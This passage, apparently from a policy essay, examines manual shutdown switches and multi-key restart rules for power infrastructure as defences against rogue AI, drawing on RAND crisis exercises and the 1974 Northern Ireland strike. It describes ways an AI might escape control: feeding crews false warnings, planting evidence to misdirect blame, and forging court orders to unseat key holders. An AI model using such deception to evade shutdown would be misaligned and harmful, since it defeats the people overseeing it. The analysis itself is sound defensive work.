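Relying on even a helpful rival is dangerous. B might warn the crew that A has planted malware in the turbine controller, and the warning might be true, or it might be a trick to make people cut off A. The crew can safely accept advice that they can check and carry out by hand, such as "unplug this cable". But if they let B monitor the network, B controls the readings they act on.

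With only a main stop switch, the crew can't offer 49 to A and 15 to B. As at the hydroelectric station described earlier, they can only threaten to cut everyone off, which here includes the rival that was helping them. Suppose A runs the station and leaves people with output worth 5, enough for a hospital and little else. Pulling the switch would cut off the hospital, so A may well doubt that the crew would do it.

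The threat becomes believable if the hospital has its own generator, or if people think they are about to lose everything anyway. They need the expensive controls from the gas plant example to bargain over shares.

### How officials behaved in RAND's exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that put people in a similar situation, though with one rogue AI threat and no bargaining. Participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories.

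Participants wanted to know who had done it because the possible culprits required incompatible responses. They thought the US might have to mobilise around Taiwan if it was China, but that they would need China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. An AI that could plant false evidence might therefore turn people against the wrong enemy, as B might do to A at the power station.

They did find some steps worth taking no matter who was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

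In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down equipment or cut it off from attack, but doubted that the government could do so. They also wanted to know which infrastructure to disconnect first. Their best guide was the government's list of critical sectors, which doesn't identify individual breakers. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the equipment, since an attacker might control its software.

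Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The designers also decided in advance that the AI would have already spread around the world, so the exercises can't show whether earlier action would have stopped it. They are still reasonable evidence that leaders in a crisis would want physical controls but wouldn't know where to find them. Infrastructure owners could partly fix this now by giving the authorities a paper list of each site's isolation points and the people who can operate them.

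### When key holders are the danger

Participants in two of the exercises also worried that putting shutdown switches in many products could threaten security and civil rights. Someone has to control the switches, and people with that power have used it for their own ends before.

In May 1974, loyalist workers in Northern Ireland went on strike against a new government in which unionists and nationalists shared power. Those who worked in the power stations reduced the electricity supply without shutting it off. The government collapsed after two weeks. The strike is good evidence that people who can run a power station and withhold its output have real bargaining power. It is also a warning, because an unelected group used that power to bring down an elected government.

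Rules meant to keep AI out can make it easier for people to abuse their control of a site. Suppose a country has 300 protected sites, each with three key holders, and restarting a site takes all three keys. Any one of the three can then keep the site shut by refusing. If each of the 900 key holders has a 1% chance per year of abusing this power, the country should expect about nine cases a year.

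If any two of the three keys were enough, two people at the same site would both have to misuse their keys. If they acted independently, this would happen about once every 11 years across the country. But in the earlier example, allowing any two key holders to restart the equipment raised the adversary's chance of success from 0.1% to 2.8%. Owners have to decide whether they fear misuse by key holders more than an adversary's success. A site that supplies a town should probably accept two keys, while a data centre holding a dangerous model should require all three.

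Key holders may also conspire, for example because they share a political cause, as the strikers in Northern Ireland did, or an employer, as the managers of a single AI company do. A company whose leaders controlled both a powerful AI and the keys to its power supply could be as hard to remove as a rogue AI. This is another reason to choose key holders from different institutions. Gruetzemacher makes the related point that a recovery would be inadequate if it restored the infrastructure but concentrated power.

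There also has to be a lawful way to replace a key holder who refuses unreasonably, and an AI could try to exploit it with a forged court order. An in-person hearing followed by a fixed delay of a few days would make that harder. A hospital can't wait a few days for electricity, so it would need its own generator, with controls its staff can work by hand.
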